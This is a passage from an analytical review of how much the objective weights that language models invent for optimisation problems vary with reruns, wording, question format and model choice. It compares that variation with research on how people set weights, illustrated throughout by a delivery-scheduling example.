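|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a machine-learning program | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Laboratory experiment | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Simulated control problem | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On the tuning task, all three of GPT-5.2's formulations scored 1.000 when the description listed the settings. With partial clues, the average score fell to 0.564 and the standard deviation rose to 0.287. With only background information, the average was 0.497 and the standard deviation was 0.280. Replacing the listed settings with partial clues increased the spread in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Removing those clues as well didn't increase it further on average.

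Some of these differences are large. Gemini 3.1 Pro's three scores on the control problem with the hard description have a mean of 0.202 and a standard deviation of 0.350. Since no score can be negative, two formulations must have scored about zero and the third about 0.61. A user who ran the request once would have had a two-in-three chance of getting a useless formulation, and no reason to suspect that another run could produce a decent one.

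The search algorithms also involve chance, but this seems to explain little of the spread. Yamada and colleagues ran the search three times on a single formulation of the tuning task, which GPT-5.2 had written from the hard description, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.032. The standard deviation between formulations was almost nine times as large, even though each formulation's score was an average over three searches.

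The exact figures are uncertain because each standard deviation is based on only three formulations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to more than six times it. Most formulations of the easy descriptions also scored close to the maximum of 1, where they had little room to differ, so part of the increase may come from the score's upper limit.

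Like a penalty, a search range is a number that the language model has to supply when the description omits it. The benchmark has valid ranges that the model could in principle have guessed, and Yamada and colleagues could mark down a formulation that missed them, but the delivery company has no penalty written down anywhere. The experiment therefore supports the idea that missing information makes runs less alike, but it doesn't show how far apart the penalties would be.

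### Weights that come from data

The choice models that Sfeir and colleagues studied contain numbers that closely resemble objective weights. A choice model predicts which option people will pick, such as a car, bus, plane or train, by giving each option a score:

$$V = \beta_0 + \beta_t \cdot \text{time} + \beta_c \cdot \text{cost}.$$

The ratio $\beta_t/\beta_c$, called the value of time, is the number of pounds a traveller would pay to save a minute, much as the penalty in the delivery example is the number of dollars the company would pay to prevent a late order. Here, though, the language model only chooses which terms to include, and statistical software estimates the coefficients from 1,000 simulated travel choices.

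Sfeir and colleagues sent the same prompt five times to each of twelve models from 2024 and 2025 to see how much the responses varied. The prompt described the variables in the data and asked for suitable formulas. How well the formulas fitted the data varied between runs of the same model, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The published code for Llama 4 Scout, one of the open-weight models, sets the temperature to 1.2, which would tend to make its runs differ more than they would at 1.

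In the rest of the study, where each model answered each prompt once, most models' formulas gave values of time close to the true one. The values from Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet varied more, partly because some of their formulas did not yield a reliable estimate of the effect of cost. The choice of terms in a formula can also change the value of time considerably. In a single session, OpenAI's o3 proposed five formulas and estimated all of them from the same data. The resulting values of time ranged from £0.197 to £0.364 a minute, or about £12 to £22 an hour.

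That is nearly a twofold difference, even with 1,000 observed choices to estimate from. Penalties for the delivery request would not necessarily vary more, since the language model might write the same familiar number each time. But if they did vary, there would be no data to narrow the differences.

### Numbers that the model writes directly

Some systems use a language model's judgement directly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge decides whether an answer to a question meets each criterion in a rubric (a marking scheme). A language model called Luna judged 82 answer-criterion pairs twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them (87%).

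The paper also tests Jev, which it classes as a decision model rather than a language model. Jev gives a probability that an answer meets a criterion, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. The researchers ran it five times on a set of chemistry answers. Depending on how they framed the question, between 4% and 36% of the answer-criterion pairs got exactly the same probability every time. Only about 3% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed under the two framings for which the paper gives a figure. Every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

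Penalties could behave similarly, with frequent small changes that affect the plan only near a breakpoint. But the rubric experiments are about verdicts, and neither judge had to decide how many points each criterion was worth, which would be the equivalent of choosing an objective weight.

*Doc2AHP* (2026) presents a method for extracting decision criteria and their weights from documents. It gives the instability of numbers that language models write directly as a reason for not relying on them, but it assumes this instability rather than measuring it. Instead, several agents (copies of a language model with different instructions) give their judgements, and a separate calculation turns these into weights that respect statements such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost".

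The closest work to the delivery problem is a study of hospital scheduling, *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026). Agents running on Qwen3.5 models played intake staff, doctors and schedulers. They gave each of three goals for a clinic's appointment schedule an importance score from 1 to 9. The goals were short waits for patients, little idle time for doctors, and little overtime. The researchers used the scores to derive objective weights.

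On a scale from 1 to 9, one weight can be at most nine times another. How much this limit matters depends on the units. If such scores were applied to the raw numbers in the delivery example, the penalty could never exceed $9, and the solver would return plan A however much the scores varied. If the goals were first rescaled by their ranges, the penalty could be anything from $6.67 to $540, which is enough to select A, B, C or D. Judged by the plans, the same scores could therefore look completely stable in one study and very unstable in another.

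Boresta and colleagues checked whether the scores varied with clinic conditions, role and procedure. When the agents discussed their scores over three rounds, the differences between roles could disappear or reverse, while averaging the scores preserved those differences. These comparisons change the instructions or the procedure, so they don't isolate run-to-run variation.

The researchers also turned the spread of the scores into a range of plausible weights. They then compared the schedule that was best for the average weights with the one that did best in the worst case over the range, and the two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons. This count compares two ways of choosing a schedule from the same range, so it doesn't show how often two runs would disagree. Suppose the delivery company considers penalties from $30 to $60 plausible. The average, $45, selects plan B. Any plan with late orders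 costs the most at the highest penalty, so a company that wants to limit the worst case acts as if the penalty were $60 and picks plan C. The two methods disagree even if nearly every run wrote a penalty below $50 and would have selected plan B.

In another experiment, Boresta and colleagues had agents choose between pairs of arrangements for an emergency department, with different waiting times and opening hours. The choices depended largely on which arrangement came first in the prompt. After accounting for order, there was evidence that the waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choice for only two of the six combinations of model and role. Sending one of these prompts 100 times with the order unchanged might therefore produce almost perfect agreement, but that agreement would be little evidence of how the agent values a shorter wait.

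### The missing measurement

A brief literature search found no study reporting the distribution of objective weights over repeated runs of the same business optimisation request, though one may exist. The search did not cover reward functions (the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training) or the points assigned to each criterion in a rubric. Language models can supply weights in both cases, so somebody may have measured the spread there.

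The indirect evidence makes it plausible that penalties vary from run to run. Repeated requests produce different formulations, and in Yamada and colleagues' experiment the formulations differed more when the description left more out. But these studies don't show how likely two runs are to write different penalties for the delivery request, or by what factor the penalties would differ.

Measures of how well a formulation performs don't show how much its weights vary between runs. Two runs with penalties of $55 and $170 both lead to plan C, so researchers who recorded only the plans would see no variation, although one penalty is about three times the other. Penalties of $49 and $51 lead to different plans, so the same researchers would see a disagreement even though the weights are nearly equal. Invented weights could therefore vary widely despite Baek's small differences in cost, or only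 slightly despite the larger differences in Yamada and colleagues' scores.

The nurse-scheduling problems that Goel and colleagues adapted could be used to measure this variation directly. The problems omit their numerical weights, so any system that uses weights has to supply its own. Goel and colleagues used the published weights only to score the schedules. Someone could send one of these problems to the same model many times and save the code from every run. They could then separate the runs that use a weighted sum from those that use a lexicographic order or a hard constraint, and divide the weight for "strongly prefers" by the weight for "slightly prefers" in each weighted sum. The results would show how widely this ratio varies between runs and whether it centres on 3, the ratio in the published data.

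## How much do wording and the choice of model move the weights?

Two planners at the delivery company would probably word the same request differently. One might write "keep delivery costs down, but avoid late orders where possible", and the other "minimise our delivery spend while trying not to deliver late". They might also use different language models, or a tool that asks the model for weights in a particular format. Any of these differences could change the penalty, but so could running the same request again with nothing changed.

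Trying each wording once doesn't show which of these is responsible. Suppose a model writes $30 in half of its runs and $100 in the other half, whatever the wording. A planner who runs each request once will get different penalties half the time and may blame the wording. With several runs of every combination, an analyst can split the logarithm of the penalty into separate effects:

$$\log w_{mqr} = \mu + a_m + b_q + c_{mq} + \varepsilon_{mqr}.$$

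Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the effect of model $m$, and $b_q$ is the effect of wording $q$. The term $c_{mq}$ allows a wording to affect one model more than another, and $\varepsilon_{mqr}$ is the variation between runs of the same combination. With only one run per combination, the analyst can't tell $c_{mq}$ and $\varepsilon_{mqr}$ apart.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Much of language models' reputation for being very sensitive to wording comes from older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews this history. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Cao and colleagues reported a 45-point gap that year between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat. Neither result is a good guide to how a current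 model would respond to two versions of the delivery request.

Sadrieh's own experiments used four newer open-weight models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, meaning that a wording that helped on one example could hurt on another. On two tests of language understanding, the share was over 70%. If penalties behave the same way, a company can't assume that a wording that is reliable for delivery requests will also work for staff rosters. Sadrieh nearly halved this variability by changing how the models learned from several wordings of each instruction, but only in models where all the parameters could be retrained.

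Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied wording on a larger scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 12,000 instructions ten times each, sent the originals and rewrites (132,000 in all) to the language model Qwen-plus, and had Grok 4 Fast grade the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades also had grades that varied less between wordings, and a linear fit explained 70% of the variation in the averages. This is probably partly a ceiling effect, because grades that average close to 100 have little room to vary. Qwen-plus also seems to have answered each version only once, so the spread between wordings includes its ordinary run-to-run variation.

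The stable instructions contained more technical terms and more explicit directions. When Xie and colleagues used an automated tool to add both to other instructions, the variance in code generation performance fell by 40.7%. In the delivery example, the tool might replace "avoid late orders" with "add a penalty in dollars for each late order". This would specify the structure and the units, and probably make the runs more alike, but it would not specify the size of the penalty.

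Neither study tested optimisation problems, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did in *OPT-Engine*. They used three descriptions of each problem, with the same numbers and constraints but increasingly complicated vocabulary and grammar. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed about the same. It also hardly changed when they added a constant to the objective, which can't affect the best plan, but it fell when they added simple constraints, such as requiring exactly one of two items to go into a knapsack.

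So a capable model can apparently handle differences in style when the request is complete. But Chen and colleagues supplied every number the formulation needed, so the model only had to copy them. Wording could have more influence on a penalty that the request leaves out, which the experiment doesn't test.

It can also be hard to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. "Avoid late orders where possible, but keep delivery costs down" contains the same two goals as the company's request in the opposite order. Many readers would hear a slightly different emphasis, and a model that raised the penalty for late orders a little would not obviously be wrong. A fairer test would list the goals as bullet points, say that their order doesn't matter, and swap them. In the emergency department experiment by Boresta and colleagues, choices depended largely on which option came first, so even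 this swap could change the weights.

### Example numbers as anchors

People's estimates can drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Stureborg and colleagues that reported anchoring in language models that judged several attributes of a text. Judging text is a different task from writing a formulation.

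A prompt for an optimisation model can contain anchors in many places. A template might show the required format with the line "penalty = 10", or a worked example from another company might contain a penalty of 1000. The 10 in the template only shows where the number goes, so it should not influence the penalty. If the company mentions that it refunds $15 for every late order, that number should influence the penalty, because the refund is part of what lateness costs.

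One could test for anchoring by running the request many times with 10 in the template and many times with 1000. Suppose the typical penalty rises from $30 to $300. The anchor has grown by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{\log 300 - \log 30}{\log 1000 - \log 10} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A result of zero would mean the template had no effect, and a result of one would mean the penalty changed in full proportion to it. In this made-up case, editing a formatting example would switch the company from plan B to plan D. Deleting the example might not remove the problem entirely, because the costs in the request could also act as anchors, and they have to stay because the solver needs them.

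### Rewordings that should change the weights

Some changes of wording should change the penalty. In the nurse-scheduling data that Goel and colleagues adapted, "prefers" stood for a weight of 2 and "strongly prefers" for a weight of 3. If a model writes the same weight for both phrases, its output does not reflect part of the request, even if that weight is the same in every run.

Tests that use only paraphrases would therefore favour the wrong sort of model, because one that writes a penalty of 100 whatever the planner says would pass them all. A good test also needs pairs of requests that should get different weights, with the higher weight going to the stronger phrase. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, some of the rewritten instructions added hedges such as "roughly", so a change in the model's output may not be an error. If a planner changes "avoid late orders" to "avoid late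 orders if it's convenient", a lower penalty is a reasonable response.

A small intended effect can be hard to detect when runs vary a lot. Raising a weight from 2 to 3 increases its natural logarithm by 0.41. If the standard deviation of the logarithm between runs is 1.15, as it is for penalties of $10, $30 and $100, an analyst would need about 65 runs of each phrase before a difference of 0.41 reached twice its standard error, and a single run of each would be almost useless.

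### Dollars, points and comparisons

A tool can ask a language model for weights in several ways. It can ask how many dollars the company should pay to prevent a late order, or how to divide 100 points between cost and lateness, or how many times as important one goal is as the other. The table shows a plausible answer to each question. (The answers are invented. The points and the comparison apply to goals that the tool has rescaled by their ranges, so that equal weights mean $60 per late order.)

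| Question | Answer | Penalty per late order | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per late order | $30 | $30 | B |
| Points out of 100 | 70 for lateness, 30 for cost | $140 | C |
| Pairwise comparison | Lateness is 3 times as important | $180 | D |

Few people would notice that the three answers disagree unless they did the conversion. Each format also makes some numbers more likely than others. Someone dividing 100 points will tend to choose multiples of five or ten, and going from 70 points for lateness to 75 raises the penalty from $140 to $180, which is enough to change the plan. The usual scale for comparisons has only whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals, so it cannot express a penalty of $90, which would need a ratio of 1.5.

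There is some evidence that the format changes the weights in practice, though it comes from grading. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to weight the criteria in rubrics whose scores are weighted sums of the verdicts on each criterion. They then measured how often the scores picked the answer that a benchmark marked as better. On the RM-Chat benchmark, this happened 74.0% of the time with equal weights, 73.1% with weights that GPT-4.1 wrote directly, and 76.9% with weights derived from pairwise comparisons.

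Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so the difference in accuracy must come from the weights. When Yang and colleagues put all the comparisons into one prompt instead of asking about each pair separately, accuracy on another benchmark, JudgeBench, fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. These gaps are only a few points, but the weights themselves could differ more, because many sets of weights favour the same answer.

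Yang and colleagues also tested a method that averages several sets of directly written weights. It did better than the basic direct prompt on five of the six benchmarks. Averaging identical sets of weights would change nothing, so this result suggests that the weights vary between runs. The evidence is weak because the two methods may also differ in other ways, such as their prompts.

In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had language models score answers on a scale of 1–5 instead of 1–10. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for the weakest of the four models and fell by 0.8 to 1.7 points for the others. This experiment, too, varied a grader's instructions. It doesn't measure variation between runs, because He and colleagues saved every response and reused it.

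### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is the best-known method for turning pairwise comparisons into weights. For each pair of goals, somebody says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose the delivery company adds emissions as a third goal. A language model judges lateness to be 3 times as important as cost, cost 3 times as important as emissions, and lateness 5 times as important as emissions. With the goals in the order lateness, cost, emissions, these answers form the matrix

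$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 3 \\ 1/5 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry $a_{ij}$ should equal $w_i/w_j$, the ratio between the weights of two goals. No set of weights satisfies this for every entry here. If lateness is 3 times as important as cost and cost is 3 times as important as emissions, lateness should be 9 times as important as emissions, but the model's entry for that pair is 5.

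AHP finds a compromise by solving

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (the largest number for which this equation has a non-zero solution). The solution $w$ is called the principal eigenvector. For three goals there is a shortcut: multiply the entries in each row, take the cube root, and divide by the total. The cube roots are 2.466, 1 and 0.405, so the weights are 0.637 for lateness, 0.258 for cost and 0.105 for emissions.

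The same eigenvalue shows how well the answers fit together. With $n$ goals, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $n$ when the comparisons agree perfectly and is larger when they don't. The consistency ratio compares the excess with what random answers would produce:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n-1)}{\mathrm{RI}_n}.$$

The random index $\mathrm{RI}_n$ is the average value of the numerator for random matrices, and Saaty gives it as 0.58 for three goals. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.039, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.033. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.1 is acceptable.

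The compromise has changed the trade-off between cost and lateness. The model rated lateness 3 times as important as cost, but the ratio of the weights is only 2.47, because the comparison between lateness and emissions lowered it. Asking about emissions would therefore change the choice of plan even if all five plans had the same emissions. In that case, the rescaled AHP weights would amount to a penalty of $148 per late order and select plan C, while the model's direct answer of 3 would amount to $180 and select plan D.

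### Why repairing a matrix doesn't make it right

Language models often give inconsistent comparisons. In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that applies AHP to customer reviews to help people choose products or hotels. They had GPT-5.2 generate criteria and comparisons for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, education and health, which produced 117 matrices. Only 67 (57%) met the 0.1 threshold for the consistency ratio, and the worst had a ratio of 0.404. After automatic repair, all 117 met the threshold.

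People fail the test too. For *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) collected 20 sets of criteria and comparisons from small groups of law students and discarded 12 because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons were inconsistent.

A repair changes some of the answers until the matrix passes. Wu and colleagues' method searches for a passing matrix on the same 1-to-9 scale that stays as close as possible to the original on a logarithmic scale. There may be more than one. Suppose the model in the delivery example had judged lateness to be only twice as important as emissions, with the other two answers still at 3. The consistency ratio would be 0.22. Three different matrices would then be equally close repairs:

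| Repair | Lateness to cost | Cost to emissions | Lateness to emissions | Penalty per late order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both 3s | 2 | 2 | 2 | $95 |
| Lower the first 3, raise the 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | $95 |
| Lower the second 3, raise the 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | $143 |

All three have a consistency ratio of 0.046. The company's request gives no reason to prefer one of them, so the penalty could depend on the order in which the program checks the entries. *Doc2AHP* warns that repairs aimed at the 0.1 threshold can distort the original preferences. Its own calculation turns statements about priority into minimum ratios between weights. This protects the order of the goals, but the language model or the software still has to choose each minimum ratio.

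Even a perfect consistency ratio shows only that the answers within one matrix agree with one another. Suppose the matrix from one run makes lateness 3 times as important as cost and 9 times as important as emissions, and cost 3 times as important as emissions. The matrix from another run makes cost twice as important as lateness and 4 times as important as emissions, and lateness twice as important as emissions. Both have a consistency ratio of zero, but the first gives a penalty of $180 and plan D, and the second gives $30 and plan B. Wu and colleagues didn't compare different matrices that GPT-5.2 wrote for the same decision, so their result doesn't show how often this happens.

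Anyone can also easily make a consistent matrix from arbitrary weights by filling in each entry with the ratio of the two weights. When a user drags a bar to change a weight, the tool that Wu and colleagues built similarly computes the ratios, rounds them to the 1-to-9 scale and repairs any inconsistency that the rounding introduces. This is useful for somebody who knows what weights they want, but a program that picked its weights at random, or a model that rated every pair of goals as equally important, could produce an equally consistent matrix.

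However, a sensible set of answers can fail the consistency test. Yang and colleagues ask a language model only which of two criteria is more important, and enter the same fixed ratio whenever it picks one. If the ratio is 3 and the model ranks lateness above cost and both above emissions, all three comparisons get a 3. The consistency ratio is then 0.117, which is above the usual threshold, although the ranking contains no contradiction. Yang and colleagues point out this side effect, and choose the ratio and the threshold separately for each benchmark. He and colleagues use a threshold of 0.15, and ask the language model for new comparisons if a repair fails. Retrying also filters the runs, so the weights that pass may look more alike than weights from the model's unfiltered answers.

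Combining several matrices is a more direct way to reduce random variation. *Doc2AHP* averages the logarithms of its agents' comparisons. If the agents' errors are independent, averaging over nine agents cuts the standard deviation to a third. Averaging doesn't correct an error the agents share, such as a tendency to answer 3 whatever the goals are.

### The same request on different models

Comparisons between language models mostly measure whether their formulations are correct. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models optimisation problems with misleading data, numbers to calculate, and future values to predict from past ones. A score of 1 meant the formulation had the right optimal value. The highest average for any type of task was 0.77, and some of the smaller models did not produce code that ran. Each model attempted each task once, so the difference between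 any two models may partly reflect variation between runs. The scores are also a poor guide to invented weights because the future values, unlike invented weights, have true answers, and the models had at least seven past observations from which to estimate each one.

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, compared GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek Math on optimisation problems. They used six prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to act as an expert, which are different instructions rather than rewordings of the same one. GPT-5 did best. Refai and Ahmed note that small errors in an objective's coefficients can alter trade-offs, and they propose measuring how far the generated objective's values differ from those of a reference objective on the same inputs. This would catch a wrong weight, but like Zhu and Xu's ranking check, it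 needs a correct reference, which the delivery company doesn't have.

The effect of a question format can depend on the model. Han and colleagues tested models on legal questions, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that took the model through the full AHP procedure. With AHP, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did noticeably worse. The final benchmark has only 60 questions, so the gain for GPT-4o-mini is about three questions, and all of these models are small and old. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a format that works for one model will work for another. In the equation for the penalty, this dependence on the model would be a large $c_{mq}$, with the question format in place of the wording.

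Models probably agree more about the order of the goals than about the sizes of the weights, because ordinary language conveys the order better. Yang and colleagues asked only about the order. They used five models from four companies, and accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between models on each of three benchmarks. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the weights were similar, though. The delivery request doesn't indicate which goal matters more, so models might disagree even about the order there.

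Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed about the same for every fixed ratio they tested from 2 upwards. For the delivery company, however, the size of the ratio can change which plan is selected. With only cost and lateness, both rescaled, a ratio of 2 in favour of lateness amounts to a penalty of $120 and selects plan C, while a ratio of 3 amounts to $180 and selects plan D.

Whether two models rank the goals in the same order is therefore a poor guide to whether they will recommend the same plan. Suppose one model weights lateness at 1.1 times cost and another at 9 times cost. Both rank lateness above cost, but the first has a penalty of $66 and selects plan C, while the second has a penalty of $540 and selects plan D. A third model might weight lateness at 0.9 times cost. It ranks cost above lateness, yet its penalty is $54 and it also selects plan C.

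## Are weights set by people any more stable?

Two runs of a language model might set the penalty for a late order at $30 and $100. Two managers at the delivery company might disagree just as widely, and one manager might give different answers on different days. Psychologists and decision analysts have studied how people set weights since at least the 1970s, and their results give a baseline for judging language models.

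### Different questions, different weights

Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, asked 70 people to evaluate hypothetical college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. The researchers inferred weights statistically from each person's overall ratings of applicants. They also obtained weights from direct trade-offs between the criteria, from pairwise comparisons of the kind used in AHP, and from asking each person to divide 100 points among the criteria. For comparison, they included a set of equal weights. Each person then compared 20 pairs of applicants, and the researchers checked how well each set of weights predicted the answers.

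The weights differed systematically from method to method. But on average the methods predicted people's comparisons about equally well, except for equal weights, which did clearly worse. A person's choices can therefore fit noticeably different sets of weights.

*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991) compared four weighting methods with 200 people, who weighted criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. The ratio method asks how many times as important one criterion is as another. The trade-off method looks for pairs of options that the person finds equally good. Pricing out asks how much money an improvement is worth, much like asking the delivery company for a penalty in dollars. Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements from the worst outcome to the best on each criterion.

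The ratio and swing methods agreed fairly well with each other, but pricing out gave different weights. The weights from pricing out were the closest to those that managers at the US Department of Energy had given, while those from the ratio and swing methods matched them poorly. The managers weren't necessarily right, but the result is a reason not to assume that methods are accurate because they agree.

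### Swing weighting and the range of outcomes

"How important is cost?" is hard to answer without knowing how much costs can vary. If all the delivery plans cost within five dollars of each other, cost should hardly affect the choice, even at a company that cares a lot about money.

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. The planner imagines a plan that is as bad as possible on both goals, with a cost of $1600 and ten late orders. Would it be better to bring the cost down to $1000 or the late orders down to zero? The preferred improvement gets 100 points, and the planner rates the other one relative to it. Suppose lateness gets 100 points and cost gets 75. Since the cost range is $600 and the lateness range is ten orders, the penalty is

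$$\frac{100}{75}\cdot\frac{600}{10} = \$80 \text{ per late order},$$

which selects plan C.

If plan D becomes unavailable, the worst cost is $1250 and the fewest possible late orders is two, so the ranges shrink to $250 and eight orders. A planner who still thinks avoiding a late order is worth $80 should value the lateness improvement at $640 and the cost improvement at $250, and so should cut the points for cost from 75 to 39. If the planner leaves them at 75, the penalty falls to about $42 per late order and the solver returns plan B.

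People tend to adjust their weights too little when the range changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested three methods in two experiments. Weights from direct ratings of importance didn't respond to the range, and swing and trade-off weights responded less than they should have. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) summarises such results with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. Fischer's experiments gave 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) also found adjustments that were too small, with an average index of 0.34. Asking about improvements therefore helps with the range problem but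 doesn't solve it.

One possible reason is that people already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people think of plausible outcomes when they judge importance, and are unwilling to change their weights when the list of options changes slightly. On this view, the weights may be sensible for the range people had in mind, and the mistake is to apply them to a different one.

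Monat illustrates the problem with three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price 70% of the weight, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. If an analyst rescales every criterion from 0 to 10 and leaves the weights alone, the cheapest car beats the most expensive one by 7.0 to 3.0, although the most expensive car costs only $200 more and is the best on everything else. (Monat prints the 3.0 as 0.3, apparently by mistake.) Monat also lists the weights that would result if the buyer adjusted them as much as the people who used swing weighting in Fischer's study. With those weights, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. With full adjustment, the most expensive car wins easily.

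Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the buyer can imagine, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, regardless of which televisions the shop has that day. A penalty in dollars per late order also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on which plans are available. But tools that ask a language model for importance scores and then rescale the goals could have this problem. An analyst could test for it by removing plan D from the request and seeing whether the scores change.

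### Splitting a goal into parts

Weights also depend on how much detail is used to describe each objective. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives and described them using three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker for weights inferred from overall judgements of the options.

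In the delivery example, if a planner gives cost and lateness equal weight after rescaling, the penalty is $60 and the solver returns plan C. If the list instead splits cost into fuel and wages, and the planner gives each of the three objectives a third of the weight, cost gets two thirds in total. The penalty falls to $30 and the solver returns plan B, although the company's business has not changed.

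Few people would divide the weight so mechanically. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) bases its correction method on a milder assumption, that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little.

The evidence is less clear for individuals than for groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over many people don't describe individual behaviour, and that averaging pulls the weights towards equality. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing a goal can either raise or lower its weight. It attributes this to people's answers mainly reflecting how they rank the goals, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. If so, people have some of the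 same trouble turning preferences into numbers that a language model has with "prefers" and "strongly prefers".

### Asking the same people again

The experiments so far changed the question or the list of options. The human equivalent of rerunning a request is asking the same person the same question later.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) addresses a closely related question. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On the controversial cases, they changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time on average, and some people did so far more often than others. Changes were more common when people took longer or found the decision harder. Similarly, tiny disturbances in a language model at temperature zero matter most when two tokens are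 nearly tied.

Luna, the language model that judged the same answers twice, changed its verdicts about as often (13% of the time). The similarity doesn't mean much, because the tasks differed and the human figure covers only controversial cases. Both figures also measure changes in decisions rather than in weights.

Studies of actual weights usually leave more time between questions. In *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016) repeatedly asked stakeholders in a Swiss water infrastructure decision to weight goals such as environmental protection and low cost. The stakeholders' weights changed over time with both methods tested, but less with swing weighting than with a variant of it. Even so, one of the six options came first or second in 92% of the surveys and interviews.

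Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023), in *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, followed three real public decisions through workshops held several months apart. People often changed how they ranked the objectives, and the changes didn't become systematically smaller over time. The most important objectives were relatively stable, and the best and worst options stayed the same. The study collected 200 questionnaires from 100 people, an average of two each, so it provides little information about how much any one person varies.

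Other researchers have found more stability. *Stability of Stated Preferences* (2023) reviews studies, almost all about environmental policy, that repeated experiments in which people choose between options with different features. The repeats came minutes to years after the originals, and the results were mostly similar. However, some of these studies drew a new sample from the same population, and a population's average can stay the same while individuals change their minds.

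Over a gap of months, people may also learn something or their circumstances may change. The changes that Lienert and Kuller measured are therefore more like the difference between two versions of a language model than the difference between two runs of the same version. Over shorter gaps, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make their weights look more stable than they are.

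### Why imprecise weights are often good enough

The best-known defence of using people's weights despite their unreliability is Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes reviewed studies that predicted an outcome from several measurements. In one of them, 80 students predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores and ratings by other students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Dawes and a colleague then replaced the judges with weighted sums. Weights chosen at random, except for having the correct sign, gave an average correlation of 0.51. Equal weights gave 0.60, and the best possible weights for that set of students gave 0.69.

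Dawes explains this with the flat maximum, an idea from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), they argued that maxima are inevitably quite flat. The ground near the top of a smooth hill is almost level, so a small step away from the summit loses very little height. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error a tenth as large causes about a hundredth of the loss.

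Something similar can happen in the delivery example, even though the company has only five plans and can't move smoothly between them. Suppose the company would really pay $55 to prevent a late order, but the language model writes $45. The solver then returns plan B instead of plan C. At $55 per late order, plan B scores 1375 and plan C scores 1360, so the mistake costs $15 by the company's own standard. Three more customers get their orders late, but the company is nearly indifferent between the two plans. If the company would really pay $200 and the language model still writes $45, the mistake costs $500, because at $200 per late order plan B scores 2100 and plan D scores 1600.

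### When the argument fails

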